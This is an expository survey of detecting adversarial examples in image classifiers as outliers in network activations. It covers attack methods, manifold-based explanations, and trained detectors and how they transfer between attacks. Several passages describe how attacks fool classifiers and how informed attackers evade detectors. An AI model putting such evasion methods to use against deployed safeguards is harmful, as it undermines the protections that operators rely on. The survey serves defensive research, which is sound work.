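# Detecting adversarial examples as outliers in the activations of deep networks

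## Adversarial examples, activations and the task of a detector

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a neural network misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Most research concerns photographs, but researchers have also built them for speech recognisers, text classifiers and malware filters. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first demonstrations against simple spam filters to 2004. In 2013, Biggio et al. and Szegedy et al. independently found an effective way to produce adversarial examples for neural networks.

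One defence is a detector, a rule that accepts an input or flags it as suspicious, usually by comparing a score with a threshold. Many detectors compute the score from activations, the numbers that a network's neurons output as they process an input. The idea is that an adversarial example produces activations that are outliers among those of clean inputs, even if the example itself looks ordinary. This idea rests on the assumption that natural data lies on or near a low-dimensional surface (the data manifold) and that the attacker's change pushes the input off it.

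### Small changes and how to measure them

Write C(x) for the class that a network assigns to an input x, and suppose that C(x) is correct. Fix a distance and a perturbation budget ε, the largest change that the attacker may make. An input x′ is then an adversarial example if

‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and C(x′) ≠ C(x).

*Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) gives almost exactly this definition. An attack is targeted if the attacker picks the wrong class in advance, and untargeted if any wrong class will do.

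In the best-known adversarial example, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy added a faint pattern to a photograph of a panda, and the image classifier GoogLeNet then labelled it a gibbon (*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, 2014). The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reproduces the picture and reports the result. The pattern changed each colour value by at most ε = 0.007, about the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can hold.

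Most experiments on detection use one of four image collections. MNIST has 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images, 32 pixels on a side, in ten classes such as trucks and airplanes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) contains photographs of house numbers. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Results on MNIST, the easiest of the four, do not always hold on the others. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) found that some defences made attacks slightly harder on MNIST but not on CIFAR-10, and they warn against testing on MNIST alone.

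Pixel values usually run from 0 to 1. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes the common ways to measure the distance between an image and its altered version. L0 counts the pixels that changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single value, so an L∞ budget of ε lets the attacker change every pixel by up to ε.

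The choice of norm matters because two changes of nearly equal L2 size can look very different. A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 × 32 pixels in three colours). Moving every number by 8/255, a standard L∞ budget for this dataset, adds a faint haze over the whole picture and gives an L2 distance of about 1.74. Turning a single pixel from black to white adds a bright dot and gives an L2 distance of about 1.73.

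The formula also omits human judgment of the image's class. Researchers rely on a small ε to preserve the true class, which usually works but not always. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) describes a test with the 2,629 CIFAR-10 images that a strong model got wrong under attack. People's accuracy was on average 25% lower on the attacked versions than on the clean originals, and the study classed 727 of the attacked images as invalid. Some of the errors reported in this literature therefore involve images that no longer show the labelled class.

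### From pixels to points in activation space

A feed-forward network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a matrix of weights A, adds a vector b, and passes each result through a simple nonlinear function. The usual choice is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With h⁰ = x as the input, layer i computes

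hⁱ = ReLU(Aⁱhⁱ⁻¹ + bⁱ).

The final layer of this kind is the last hidden layer. Another weighted sum of its outputs gives each class k a raw score zₖ, called a logit. The softmax function then converts the logits into positive numbers that add up to 1, giving class k the value exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). The network predicts the class with the largest value, and people commonly read that value as its confidence.

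A layer with d neurons outputs d numbers for each input. These numbers are the coordinates of a point that represents the input in a d-dimensional space, called the layer's activation space. The same image has a different position in every layer's space.

A toy ReLU layer has two inputs and two neurons, with weights (3, −4) and (−2, 5) and b = 0. The input (0.6, 0.4) gives the activations (0.2, 0.8). If each input changes by 0.1, to (0.5, 0.5), the sums become −0.5 and 1.5, and the ReLU sets the first to zero, so the activations become (0, 1.5). The shift in activation space is about five times as long as the shift in the input.

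Real layers have far more inputs, so small changes to each input can add up to a much larger effect. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a single weighted sum of n inputs whose weights have average magnitude m. An attacker who raises each input by ε where its weight is positive and lowers it by ε where its weight is negative increases the sum by εmn. The effect therefore grows with n, even though each pixel still changes by only ε.

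Random noise has no such effect, because its contributions mostly cancel. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured the difference on a CIFAR-10 network that classified 82.6% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy was 79.2% with random noise and at most 7% under attacks with perturbations of matching size.

The logits are weighted sums of the last hidden layer's activations, so flat boundaries divide that layer's space into one region per class. Every adversarial example lands in a wrong region, but it may land either among the training images of that region's class or in a part of the region where clean images rarely fall. A detector that works on activations assumes that adversarial examples land where clean images are rare.

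The softmax output is a poor warning sign, though it would be easier to monitor than the activations. On a preprocessed version of CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, Goodfellow and colleagues got a network to misclassify 87% of the images, and it gave the wrong classes an average probability of 96.6%. A network can also give a confident answer when the input doesn't resemble its training data. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, which gave its predicted class a probability of 91%.

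### The attacks that recur in experiments

The fast gradient method (FGM, or FGSM for its usual "sign" version), from Goodfellow and colleagues, shifts all the pixels at once by a small amount in the direction that raises the network's error. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) introduced the basic iterative method (BIM), which takes many smaller steps while keeping the total change within the budget. Feinman and colleagues use two versions of BIM. BIM-A stops as soon as the predicted class changes, just past the decision boundary, while BIM-B continues for a fixed number of steps and ends well beyond it. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency-map attack (JSMA), which changes only the few pixels that most push the network toward a chosen wrong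 class. On MNIST, JSMA succeeded 97% of the time while altering about 4% of the pixels on average.

Carlini and Wagner's optimisation attack searches for the smallest change that produces a chosen class. Some papers call it C&W, while others, such as *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018), call it Opt. Its confidence setting, κ, matters a good deal for detection. At κ = 0 the attack produces an image that only just falls into the chosen class. A larger κ makes the attack continue until the logit of that class exceeds every other logit by κ, which gives a high-confidence adversarial example that lies well past the decision boundary.

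These attacks differ greatly in strength, and stopping the fast gradient method is an easy test for a defence. Defensive distillation, a training method, cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the optimisation attack then succeeded against it on every image.

Adversarial examples do not depend on exact control of the pixels either. Kurakin and colleagues printed adversarial ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed them with a phone, and the classifier still misclassified a large fraction of them.

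### Why flag an input instead of classifying it

By 2017 researchers had proposed many defences meant to make networks classify adversarial examples correctly, but according to Carlini and Wagner none of them worked. Several groups therefore turned to detection, since a system that rejects a suspicious input does not have to classify it correctly.

Networks have since become better at classifying adversarial examples correctly, chiefly through adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples with their correct labels to the training data. But robust models are still less accurate on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. The most robust model for CIFAR-10 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, against 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Under attack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, its accuracy falls to 75.28%, so it still misclassifies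 about a quarter of the images. Adding a detector to a finished network leaves the weights unchanged, so the network's predictions on clean inputs stay the same, but the detector raises false alarms on some of them.

A system can discard a flagged input or pass it to a person, as Hendrycks and Gimpel suggest for difficult medical diagnoses. NIST describes a commercial detector of phishing pages that sends the cases it marks as uncertain to security analysts. Among 4,600 such cases, researchers identified 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had cropped, masked or blurred images without using optimisation, and these changes are cruder than those the ε-definition is meant to cover. Human review also takes time, since the other 4,500 cases went to the analysts too.

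### Error rates

With adversarial examples as the positives, a detector's true positive rate is the share of adversarial examples it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of clean inputs it flags by mistake. A stricter threshold flags more inputs and so raises both rates. To compare detectors without choosing a threshold, researchers report the AUC (also AUROC), the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold varies. The AUC is also the chance that a random adversarial example gets a more suspicious score than a random clean input, an interpretation that Hendrycks and Gimpel also give. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

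Suppose two adversarial images score 0.9 and 0.6 and two clean ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The adversarial image scores higher in three of the four pairings of an adversarial image with a clean one, so the AUC is 75%. A threshold of 0.8 catches one adversarial image with no false alarms, and lowering it to 0.5 catches both but also flags one clean image.

A detector's AUC depends on the attack and the set of clean inputs used to measure it. For one detector on one CIFAR-10 network, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports an AUC of 98.2% against projected gradient descent (PGD), a close relative of the basic iterative method, and 88.0% against the fast gradient method. Feinman and colleagues and Ma and colleagues also include images with random noise in the clean set, so that a detector cannot score well just by flagging every disturbed image.

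The AUC also does not depend on how rare attacks are. If one input in a thousand is adversarial, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 5% raises about 55 false alarms for each attack it catches.

### An opponent who chooses the input

Detecting adversarial examples resembles detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which the process that generated the training data would be very unlikely to produce. Hendrycks and Gimpel test detection of such inputs by mixing a dataset's test images with images from elsewhere. The largest softmax probability is an imperfect measure of confidence, but it still separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUC of 95%.

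Bulusu, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020), in *Anomalous Instance Detection in Deep Learning*, call out-of-distribution inputs unintentional anomalies, which arise independently of the network that receives them, whereas an attacker designs an adversarial example against a particular model. A photograph of a street stays the same when someone installs a detector, but an attacker can respond to the detector and needs only one input that passes.

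How well a detector does therefore depends on what the attacker knows. An oblivious attacker may know everything about the classifier, including its weights, but doesn't know that a detector is present. An informed attacker also knows the detector and its parameters, and looks for inputs that fool both classifier and detector. Carlini and Wagner call these the zero-knowledge and the perfect-knowledge adversary. They add an intermediate case, in which the attacker knows what kind of detector is in place but not its parameters. That attacker can train a substitute, attack it, and hope that the results transfer to the real system, as adversarial examples often do. Even against oblivious attacks, the least demanding test, six of the ten detectors in their study did much worse than their inventors had believed. Informed attacks got past all ten.

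## The claim that adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold

The manifold hypothesis is the assumption that natural data lies on or near a low-dimensional surface. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, but a point picked at random from that space looks like television static. Photographs of cats differ in pose, lighting, fur and background, and gradual changes in these features form a surface that occupies very little of the space.

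In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) built a dataset, FONTS, whose data manifold they knew exactly. It contains the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated by random amounts. Each image has 784 pixels, but for a given letter and font, the six numbers that describe these transformations determine every pixel, so the images of that letter in that font form a six-dimensional manifold.

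Nobody has such a formula for photographs, so researchers estimate the dimension from samples. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports two estimates for the images of one CIFAR-10 class. Counting the directions in which the images vary appreciably gives about 10, and using the distances between neighbouring images gives about 20.

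Feinman and colleagues give an intuition for how this picture could lead to a detector. Moving along the surface can turn an image of one class into an image of another. An adversarial change alters the network's prediction without altering what the image shows, so it must push the image off the surface. The attacker can change all 3,072 numbers in the image, but only about 20 independent directions keep it on the surface. On average, 20/3,072 of a random change's squared length, or about 0.7%, would lie along the surface, and the probability that the changed image stays exactly on the surface is zero.

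This reasoning has gaps because a harmless-looking change can stay on the data manifold. For example, rotating an image of a letter by two degrees preserves its meaning and keeps it on the manifold. Attackers also don't choose their changes at random.

Stutz and colleagues give a better argument, for attacks that follow the gradient of the network's error L (the direction in which the error rises fastest). Training drives the error close to zero on natural data. Suppose that L is constant along the surface near an image x. Then for any small step v along the surface,

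∇L(x) · v = 0,

which means that the gradient is perpendicular to the surface. An attack that follows it leaves the surface at a right angle. The premise fails wherever the network still makes mistakes on natural images near x.

### Pockets, linearity and tilted boundaries

The manifold hypothesis doesn't explain why a wrong class lies so close to almost every image. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy et al., 2013) described adversarial examples as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image rarely finds. On MNIST, adversarial changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced a network's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet accuracy was still 51%. The paper compared the pockets to the rational numbers, which lie arbitrarily close to every real number even though a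 real number picked at random is almost never rational.

Goodfellow and colleagues rejected the pockets explanation and attributed adversarial examples to linearity, since many small changes can add up in a weighted sum. When they varied the size of the step in the attack's direction, they found the wrong class across a wide, unbroken range of sizes, which isolated pockets would not produce. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes. Where a deep network and a simple linear classifier both misclassified an adversarial digit, they chose the same wrong class 84.6% of the time. This agreement is easier to explain if both models have learned roughly the same linear rule than if each has its own scattered pockets.

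Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected that the linear argument considers only how the attacker's effect on a neuron grows with the number of pixels. The neuron's response to the original image grows too, so the ratio of the two stays the same. Tanay and Griffin enlarged MNIST images of 3s and 7s from 28 to 200 pixels on a side and trained a linear classifier at each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

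They also constructed a problem in which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. The left half of every image is noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the noise, so an attacker must turn the right half grey to reach the boundary. A person would then be unsure of the class too.

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation is that a boundary can separate the classes well and still lie very close to the data, if it tilts along a direction in which the data barely varies. Two dimensions are enough to show this. Put one class at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0), and classify a point by the sign of

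0.1·x₁ + x₂.

The two points score 0.1 and −0.1, so the rule classifies both correctly. The boundary is the line x₂ = −0.1·x₁. An attacker who starts at (1, 0) and moves along the axis on which the data lies has to travel a distance of 1 to reach the boundary. Moving straight down takes only 0.1, and the shortest route is 0.1/√1.01, or about 0.0995. At (1, −0.2) the score is −0.1, so the rule misclassifies that point by the same margin by which it classified (1, 0) correctly.

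Classifying by the sign of x₁ alone would be equally accurate, and its vertical boundary would be at a distance of 1 from each class. The data gives no reason to prefer this boundary, because neither class varies in x₂. Replacing 0.1 with a smaller positive number moves the tilted boundary arbitrarily close to the classes without causing any errors. If x₂ varied slightly, with a standard deviation of 0.03, the tilted rule with 0.1 would still misclassify only about 0.04% of points.

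Tanay and Griffin work out a more extreme case, with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in the other. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the class of only 0.2% of the data. In their experiments with linear classifiers, the strength of the adversarial examples depended on regularisation, a penalty on large weights. With too little regularisation, the classifier fitted quirks of the training set by tilting along directions of low variance.

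The tilted boundary also explains why random noise is harmless. In 3,072 dimensions, a random change of length 0.1 typically moves a point only about 0.002 towards any particular boundary.

### Where an adversarial example can land

The attacked point (1, −0.2) is easy to detect because the rule assigns it to the class at (−1, 0), which is about 2 away. A score that measures how densely the predicted class's training points surround the attacked point would flag it.

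Feinman and colleagues distinguish three places where an adversarial example off the manifold may lie. It may be far from the surface of the wrong class, like the point above. It may be near that surface but far from the decision boundary, as it would be in one of the pockets that Szegedy and colleagues describe. Or it may be near the boundary at a point where the surfaces of both classes are close together.

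A density score can easily catch an example that is far from the wrong class's surface, but it may miss one that is near the boundary or in a pocket. A measure of the network's uncertainty may help with an example near the boundary. An example in a pocket is the hardest to detect, because it is close to the wrong class and far from the boundary. Feinman and colleagues compute density in the last hidden layer, where they expect the surfaces to be simpler than in pixel space.

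All three positions are off the manifold, by assumption. An adversarial example on the manifold has no place in the scheme.

### Adversarial examples on the manifold

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the claim that adversarial inputs lie off the data manifold, using data defined by a simple formula. The two classes are concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million random points. It made no errors on 20 million more.

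Next they attacked the network while keeping each point on its sphere by rescaling it to its original length after each step. The attack still found errors. On the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 from the starting point, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. These adversarial examples lie on the manifold by construction. Since the data covers each sphere evenly, they have the same density as correctly classified points on the same sphere, so no density score in the input space could distinguish them from those points.

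Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that holds for every classifier of these spheres. If it classifies a share p of the inner sphere correctly, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

where n is the number of dimensions and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. For n = 500 and an error rate of 1%, this gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. For one error in a million it gives about 0.21, so making errors ten thousand times rarer only doubles the distance. The reason is that nearly all the area of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to its equator, wherever one places the poles. The errors are farthest from other points on average when they form a single cap around a pole, but even that cap must reach almost to the equator to hold 1% of the area.

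"Adversarial Spheres" concludes that, for this dataset, there is "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic of an adversarial example". However, the spheres are a poor model of photographs. Each is a 499-dimensional surface in a 500-dimensional space, very unlike a 20-dimensional surface in a 3,072-dimensional space. The same attack found no errors when the space had fewer than 100 dimensions.

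Gilmer and colleagues also checked MNIST and found that geometry does much less there to force errors close to the data. They constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits and lies at an average distance of 6.59 from the digits. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3. According to the review in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), later theorems show that adversarial examples are inevitable for some broad families of data but not when each class is sufficiently localised.

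Stutz and colleagues used ordinary attacks with an L∞ budget of 0.3 on 1,000 test images from FONTS, then searched for the point on the true surface closest to each adversarial example. The closest point was almost always the original image, so the attack had left the surface at nearly a right angle, as the gradient argument predicts. They found the same on EMNIST, a larger relative of MNIST, where they approximated the surface near each image by a flat space through its 50 nearest neighbours.

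The EMNIST measurement is the best direct support for the off-manifold claim. Stutz and colleagues point out that it can't be used for detection because it starts from the original image, which a detector never has.

They then looked for adversarial examples on the data manifold. On FONTS they altered the shift, rotation and other parameters instead of the pixels. For real images they trained a generative network on each class, with a decoder that turns ten numbers into an image, and altered those numbers. They found adversarial examples on all their datasets, though these were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial examples. The changes were meaningful, such as removing the tail of a handwritten 8. The decoders were imperfect, so on real data some of these images were probably slightly off the manifold.

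Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. As test error fell with more data, attacks along the data manifold succeeded less often, while the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They therefore regard on-manifold adversarial examples as ordinary mistakes on natural-looking inputs. If so, more data will reduce the errors that an outlier detector cannot flag, but the off-manifold errors will remain.

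### Boundaries that follow the data

Tanay and Griffin's mathematics covers only linear classifiers. Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021) propose in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* that deep networks train in two phases. In the first few passes through the data, a phase they call clinging, the decision boundary moves close to the whole image surface. It then slowly develops shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. In a network that separates cats from guacamole, the boundary ends up just below the cats and just above the guacamole. The tilted line is a simple case, since it runs 0.1 below one class and 0.1 above the other.

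On this account, nearby adversarial examples are a by-product of what makes networks easy to train. If the network's confidence changes steeply as an input leaves the surface, shallow dimples in the decision boundary are enough to fit the labels, but a short step off the surface also crosses the boundary. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, which requires sharper bends in the boundary and can reduce accuracy on clean images.

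Shamir and colleagues could observe both phases directly only in toy problems with two or three dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 network, they tracked the average distance from test images to the decision boundary. This distance fell rapidly in the first few passes and then fluctuated, which fits the model, although it was already small at the start.

They also split adversarial changes into a part along the surface and a part perpendicular to it. They approximated the surface with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. In the examples they show, the perpendicular part alone almost changed the predicted class. The part along the surface barely affected the logits, but it looked meaningful. In an attack that turned an 8 into a 2, it began to open the loops of the 8. Attacks restricted to the approximate surface could still succeed but needed much larger changes.

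*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) analyzes a simple case in which the data lies in a linear subspace of a d-dimensional input space. Training changes only the first layer's weights, which start as random numbers with variance 1/d. Each gradient step adds multiples of training inputs to a neuron's weights. Those inputs lie entirely within the subspace, so the part of the weights perpendicular to it keeps its random starting value throughout training. This part does not affect the network's output on the training data, but it responds to any perturbation that leaves the subspace.

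The m neurons of the hidden layer feed into the output with weights of ±1/√m. If half of them are active and the subspace is small compared with d, the leftover random weights give the output a slope of about √½, or 0.7, off the subspace. A short step of length t in the worst off-subspace direction therefore shifts the output by about 0.7t. This slope doesn't shrink as d grows, while the length of an input with entries of fixed typical size grows like √d, so in high dimensions a step that is tiny compared with the input can change the network's answer. Smaller starting weights would reduce the slope, as would a penalty that shrinks all weights during training, similar to the regularisation in Tanay and Griffin's experiments.

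### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that adversarial examples arise because networks learn "non-robust features" from the data. These are patterns in images that help to predict the class but that people ignore or don't notice, and a small change to the image can reverse them. On this view, an adversarial change would add something typical of the wrong class, even if it looks like noise.

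Shamir and colleagues describe a simplified form of the main experiment with two classes, cats and guacamole. A first network learns to tell them apart. The experimenters then turn every training image into an adversarial example of the opposite class and label it with that class. They train a second network on these images alone, so every picture of a cat in its training set is labeled "guacamole". The second network still labels a significant fraction of unaltered cat photographs as cats. The adversarial changes must therefore contain information that also holds for natural images.

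Shamir and colleagues think geometry can explain the result, and the tilted line illustrates how. If we move (1, 0) to (1, −0.2) and label it negative, and move (−1, 0) to (−1, 0.2) and label it positive, the old rule, the sign of 0.1·x₁ + x₂, fits the relabelled points perfectly. A network that learned this rule from them would classify the original points correctly. But a rule that calls everything with x₁ > 0 negative and everything else positive also fits the relabelled points, and it gets both original points wrong. The data alone doesn't determine which rule a network will learn. In the experiment with images, the network must have learned a good deal from the small changes, although the visible shapes would have fitted the labels just as well.

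The two explanations are compatible, and Shamir and colleagues suggest that the fragile features correspond to the directions off the manifold. The emphasis still matters for a detector, because if an adversarial change adds a pattern that natural guacamole images also contain, only the combination of that pattern with the shape of a cat is unusual. The detector then has to use features that register the combination.

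### Class regions that fill the input space

Salvatore and colleagues studied the region of input space that a network assigns to each class, instead of the data manifold. For each class, they started from random noise and followed the gradient until the network gave the class a probability above 90%. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting inputs varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for real images by the same measure. On ImageNet, the resulting inputs varied in more than 130,000 of 150,528 dimensions, and real images in about 20. A region that extends in almost every dimension passes close to every image, including images of other classes.

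The same held for CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. The images it matched strongly with a caption varied in over 135,000 dimensions, even when the caption was a meaningless string of letters.

Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher accuracy under attack had class regions of lower dimension, down to about 250 for the most robust. Their regions were also farther from random starting points. This is a correlation, and the search method may strengthen it. The search starts from noise that varies equally in every dimension and stops at its first success, so the samples from an easily fooled network will keep most of the noise's dimensions.

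Most of such a region lies far from any natural image, so one would expect adversarial examples to be off the manifold. But Salvatore and colleagues say leaving the manifold can't be the full explanation, and they cite the on-manifold examples of Stutz and colleagues.

*GeoDetect* (2026) reports that attacks shifted CLIP's embeddings, the vectors that the network computes from images, towards directions that are rare among the embeddings of clean images. The images were photographs from ImageNet-V2, a newer test set for ImageNet classifiers. The paper's theory assumes that clean embeddings lie near a manifold, but the measurement is informative without that assumption. The measurement concerns activations, whereas Stutz and colleagues measured distances between images in pixel space, and neither kind of result implies the other.

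### Off the manifold, low density and unusual activations

Researchers often conflate three claims about adversarial examples: that they lie off the manifold in pixel space, that they lie where natural data has low density, and that they look unusual in the layer a detector reads. A detector on activations requires only the third.

An input's distance from the data manifold does not determine its density. A photograph of a rare animal in strange light lies on the manifold of photographs but in a region of low density. Camera noise puts most real photographs slightly off any smooth surface, so an adversarial change no larger than this noise can move an image off the surface without moving it into a region of low density. Some adversarial images are both off the manifold and improbable. Certain background pixels in EMNIST are constant, and Stutz and colleagues note that an attack that alters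 them produces an image with zero probability under the data distribution.

Unusual pixels need not produce unusual activations, because a layer can map very different inputs to the same point. For example, a layer might have a single neuron that computes 0.1·x₁ + x₂, with no ReLU. The adversarial point (1, −0.2) gives −0.1, and so does the clean point (−1, 0), which is in the class that the rule assigns to the adversarial point. In the input space, the adversarial point is off the line that contains the data and about 2 away from that class, but no detector that reads only this neuron can tell the two points apart.

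Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015) showed that attackers can do something similar to deep image classifiers, in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*. They took an image x and a "guide" image g of a different class, and searched for an altered image x′ that minimises

‖h(x′) − h(g)‖² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε,

where h(x) stands for the activations of a chosen layer. The results still looked like x to a person, but their activations closely resembled those of g. They also looked generic, like the activations of natural images.

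Most attacks search only for an input that the network misclassifies. The activations this input produces in the intermediate layers may well be unusual, and a detector could use that to identify it. The experiment rules out the stronger claim that a small change to an image must leave a visible trace in a given layer.

In a feed-forward network, an attacker who exactly matches g's activations at one layer also matches them at every later layer, because the later layers receive only that layer's outputs. But the budget keeps the pixels of x′ close to x, so the activations must differ from those of g somewhere between the input and the matched layer. A detector that reads several layers could use this difference, but only if the activations at those earlier layers also differ from those of other natural images.

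## Detectors trained on inner-layer activations

The most direct way to find out whether adversarial examples leave a trace in a layer's activations is to train a second network, the detector, to look for one. The defender freezes the classifier, attacks its training images, and trains the detector to distinguish the activations of attacked images from those of clean ones. This requires no theory of manifolds or densities, but the detector learns only from the attacks the defender included.

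### A detector branch on a residual network

Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017) built such a detector for CIFAR-10 in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*. Their classifier was a 32-layer residual network, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input. It classified 91.3% of clean test images correctly.

The network is convolutional, so its layers slide small filters across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of activations that show how strongly the filter responded at each position. Deeper groups of residual blocks output more maps, each with a coarser grid. The first group outputs 16 maps of 32 × 32 positions, the second 32 maps of 16 × 16, and the third 64 maps of 8 × 8.

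Metzen and colleagues trained their detector on 45,000 images and one adversarial version of each, so a detector that always gives the same answer would be right only half the time. The detector is a small convolutional network that branches off the classifier and outputs p, the estimated probability that the input is adversarial. Training minimises −log p on adversarial examples and −log(1 − p) on clean ones, and changes only the detector's weights.

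They trained a separate detector for each attack: the fast gradient method, the basic iterative method in L∞ and L2 versions, and DeepFool. DeepFool approximates nearby decision boundaries as flat, steps to the nearest one, and repeats until the predicted class changes, so it tends to find very small perturbations. The L∞ budgets for the first two methods ranged from 1 to 4 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

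Metzen and colleagues tried five attachment points for the detector, from the image to the output of the third group of blocks. The output of the first group worked best against the fast and iterative methods. At that depth the network has already extracted some abstract features but still has the full 32 × 32 grid, so a faint pixel-level pattern can survive. The output of the third group worked best against DeepFool. The paper gives no reason, but one possibility is that DeepFool's examples lie just past a decision boundary, which may be easier to recognise close to the layer where the network makes its decision.

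Detector accuracy was above 80% for every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that cut it below 10%. People could not see any of the changes the attacks made. Attacks with larger budgets generally fooled the classifier more often but were also easier to detect.

These accuracies come from a test set that was half clean and half attacked images, and they do not show how many of the errors were missed attacks and how many were false alarms. The attacked half also included images that the classifier still got right. If an attack leaves the classifier with 29% accuracy, then 29% of the images counted as adversarial did not fool it. The detector was therefore learning to recognise images altered by an attack algorithm, whether or not the attack succeeded.

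Metzen and colleagues repeated the experiment on ten ImageNet classes with another classifier, VGG16. Detector accuracy was at least 85%, except against the L2 iterative method at its smallest perturbation budget, where it was no better than chance. But a detector trained on the same attack with three times the budget reached 78% accuracy on those small-budget examples, so they were detectable even though training on them had failed.

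Their explanation, based on Tanay and Griffin's tilted boundaries, is that a detector could learn to recognise inputs that have moved off the data manifold towards a nearby boundary. For this to work on new images, the attack must alter images in a consistent way. If its changes were drawn at random from many equally good ones, a small detector would have little to learn.

### Carrying a detector over to other attacks

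A defender can't know which attack will be used, so Metzen and colleagues tested each detector on attacks it was not trained on. Detectors trained on attacks with small perturbation budgets worked reasonably well against larger ones, but detectors trained on large budgets did not work well against smaller ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports the same weakness in a similar detector from another group.

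Detectors trained on the L2 version of an attack method also worked well against its L∞ version, and vice versa. On CIFAR-10, detectors trained on the iterative method also detected examples from the weaker fast method, but those trained on the fast method did poorly against the iterative one. Metzen and colleagues conclude that detectors transfer best between similar attacks and from stronger attacks to weaker ones.

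DeepFool fits this rule only in part. Detectors trained on it generalised well to the other attacks on the ImageNet classes but not on CIFAR-10, even though it was among the strongest attacks there. Detectors trained on the iterative method handled DeepFool relatively well on CIFAR-10, so the two attacks must share some detectable features, but detectors trained only on DeepFool did not reliably learn them.

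This makes a high score hard to interpret for a method that must be trained on attacks. The score is evidence of how well the method detects the attacks in its training set and close variants, but much weaker evidence of how well it would detect new ones. Training on strong attacks that make only small changes helps, but nobody can list all the ways of choosing those changes.

Later experiments show that a detector's results on "unseen" attacks depend heavily on which attacks are chosen. *Unleashing the Power of Pre-trained Encoders for Universal Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) reports that a detector trained only on the fast gradient method averaged 99.8% accuracy on other gradient attacks, most of which are variants of that method. The detector's F1 score, which penalises both missed attacks and false alarms, fell to 84% on TIPIM, an attack that differed more.

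*Adversarial Sample Detection Through Neural Network Transport Dynamics* (2023) also trained detectors on the fast gradient method alone. One of them worked only on variants of that method, while the paper's own detector generalised well. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) trained detectors on the fast gradient method and projected gradient descent, then tested them on Carlini and Wagner's attack. The paper's own method was 97.5% accurate, and four others ranged from 49.5% to 90%. How well a detector transfers to new attacks thus depends on what it measures as well as on the attacks used to train it, although each of these comparisons comes from the inventors of the winning method.

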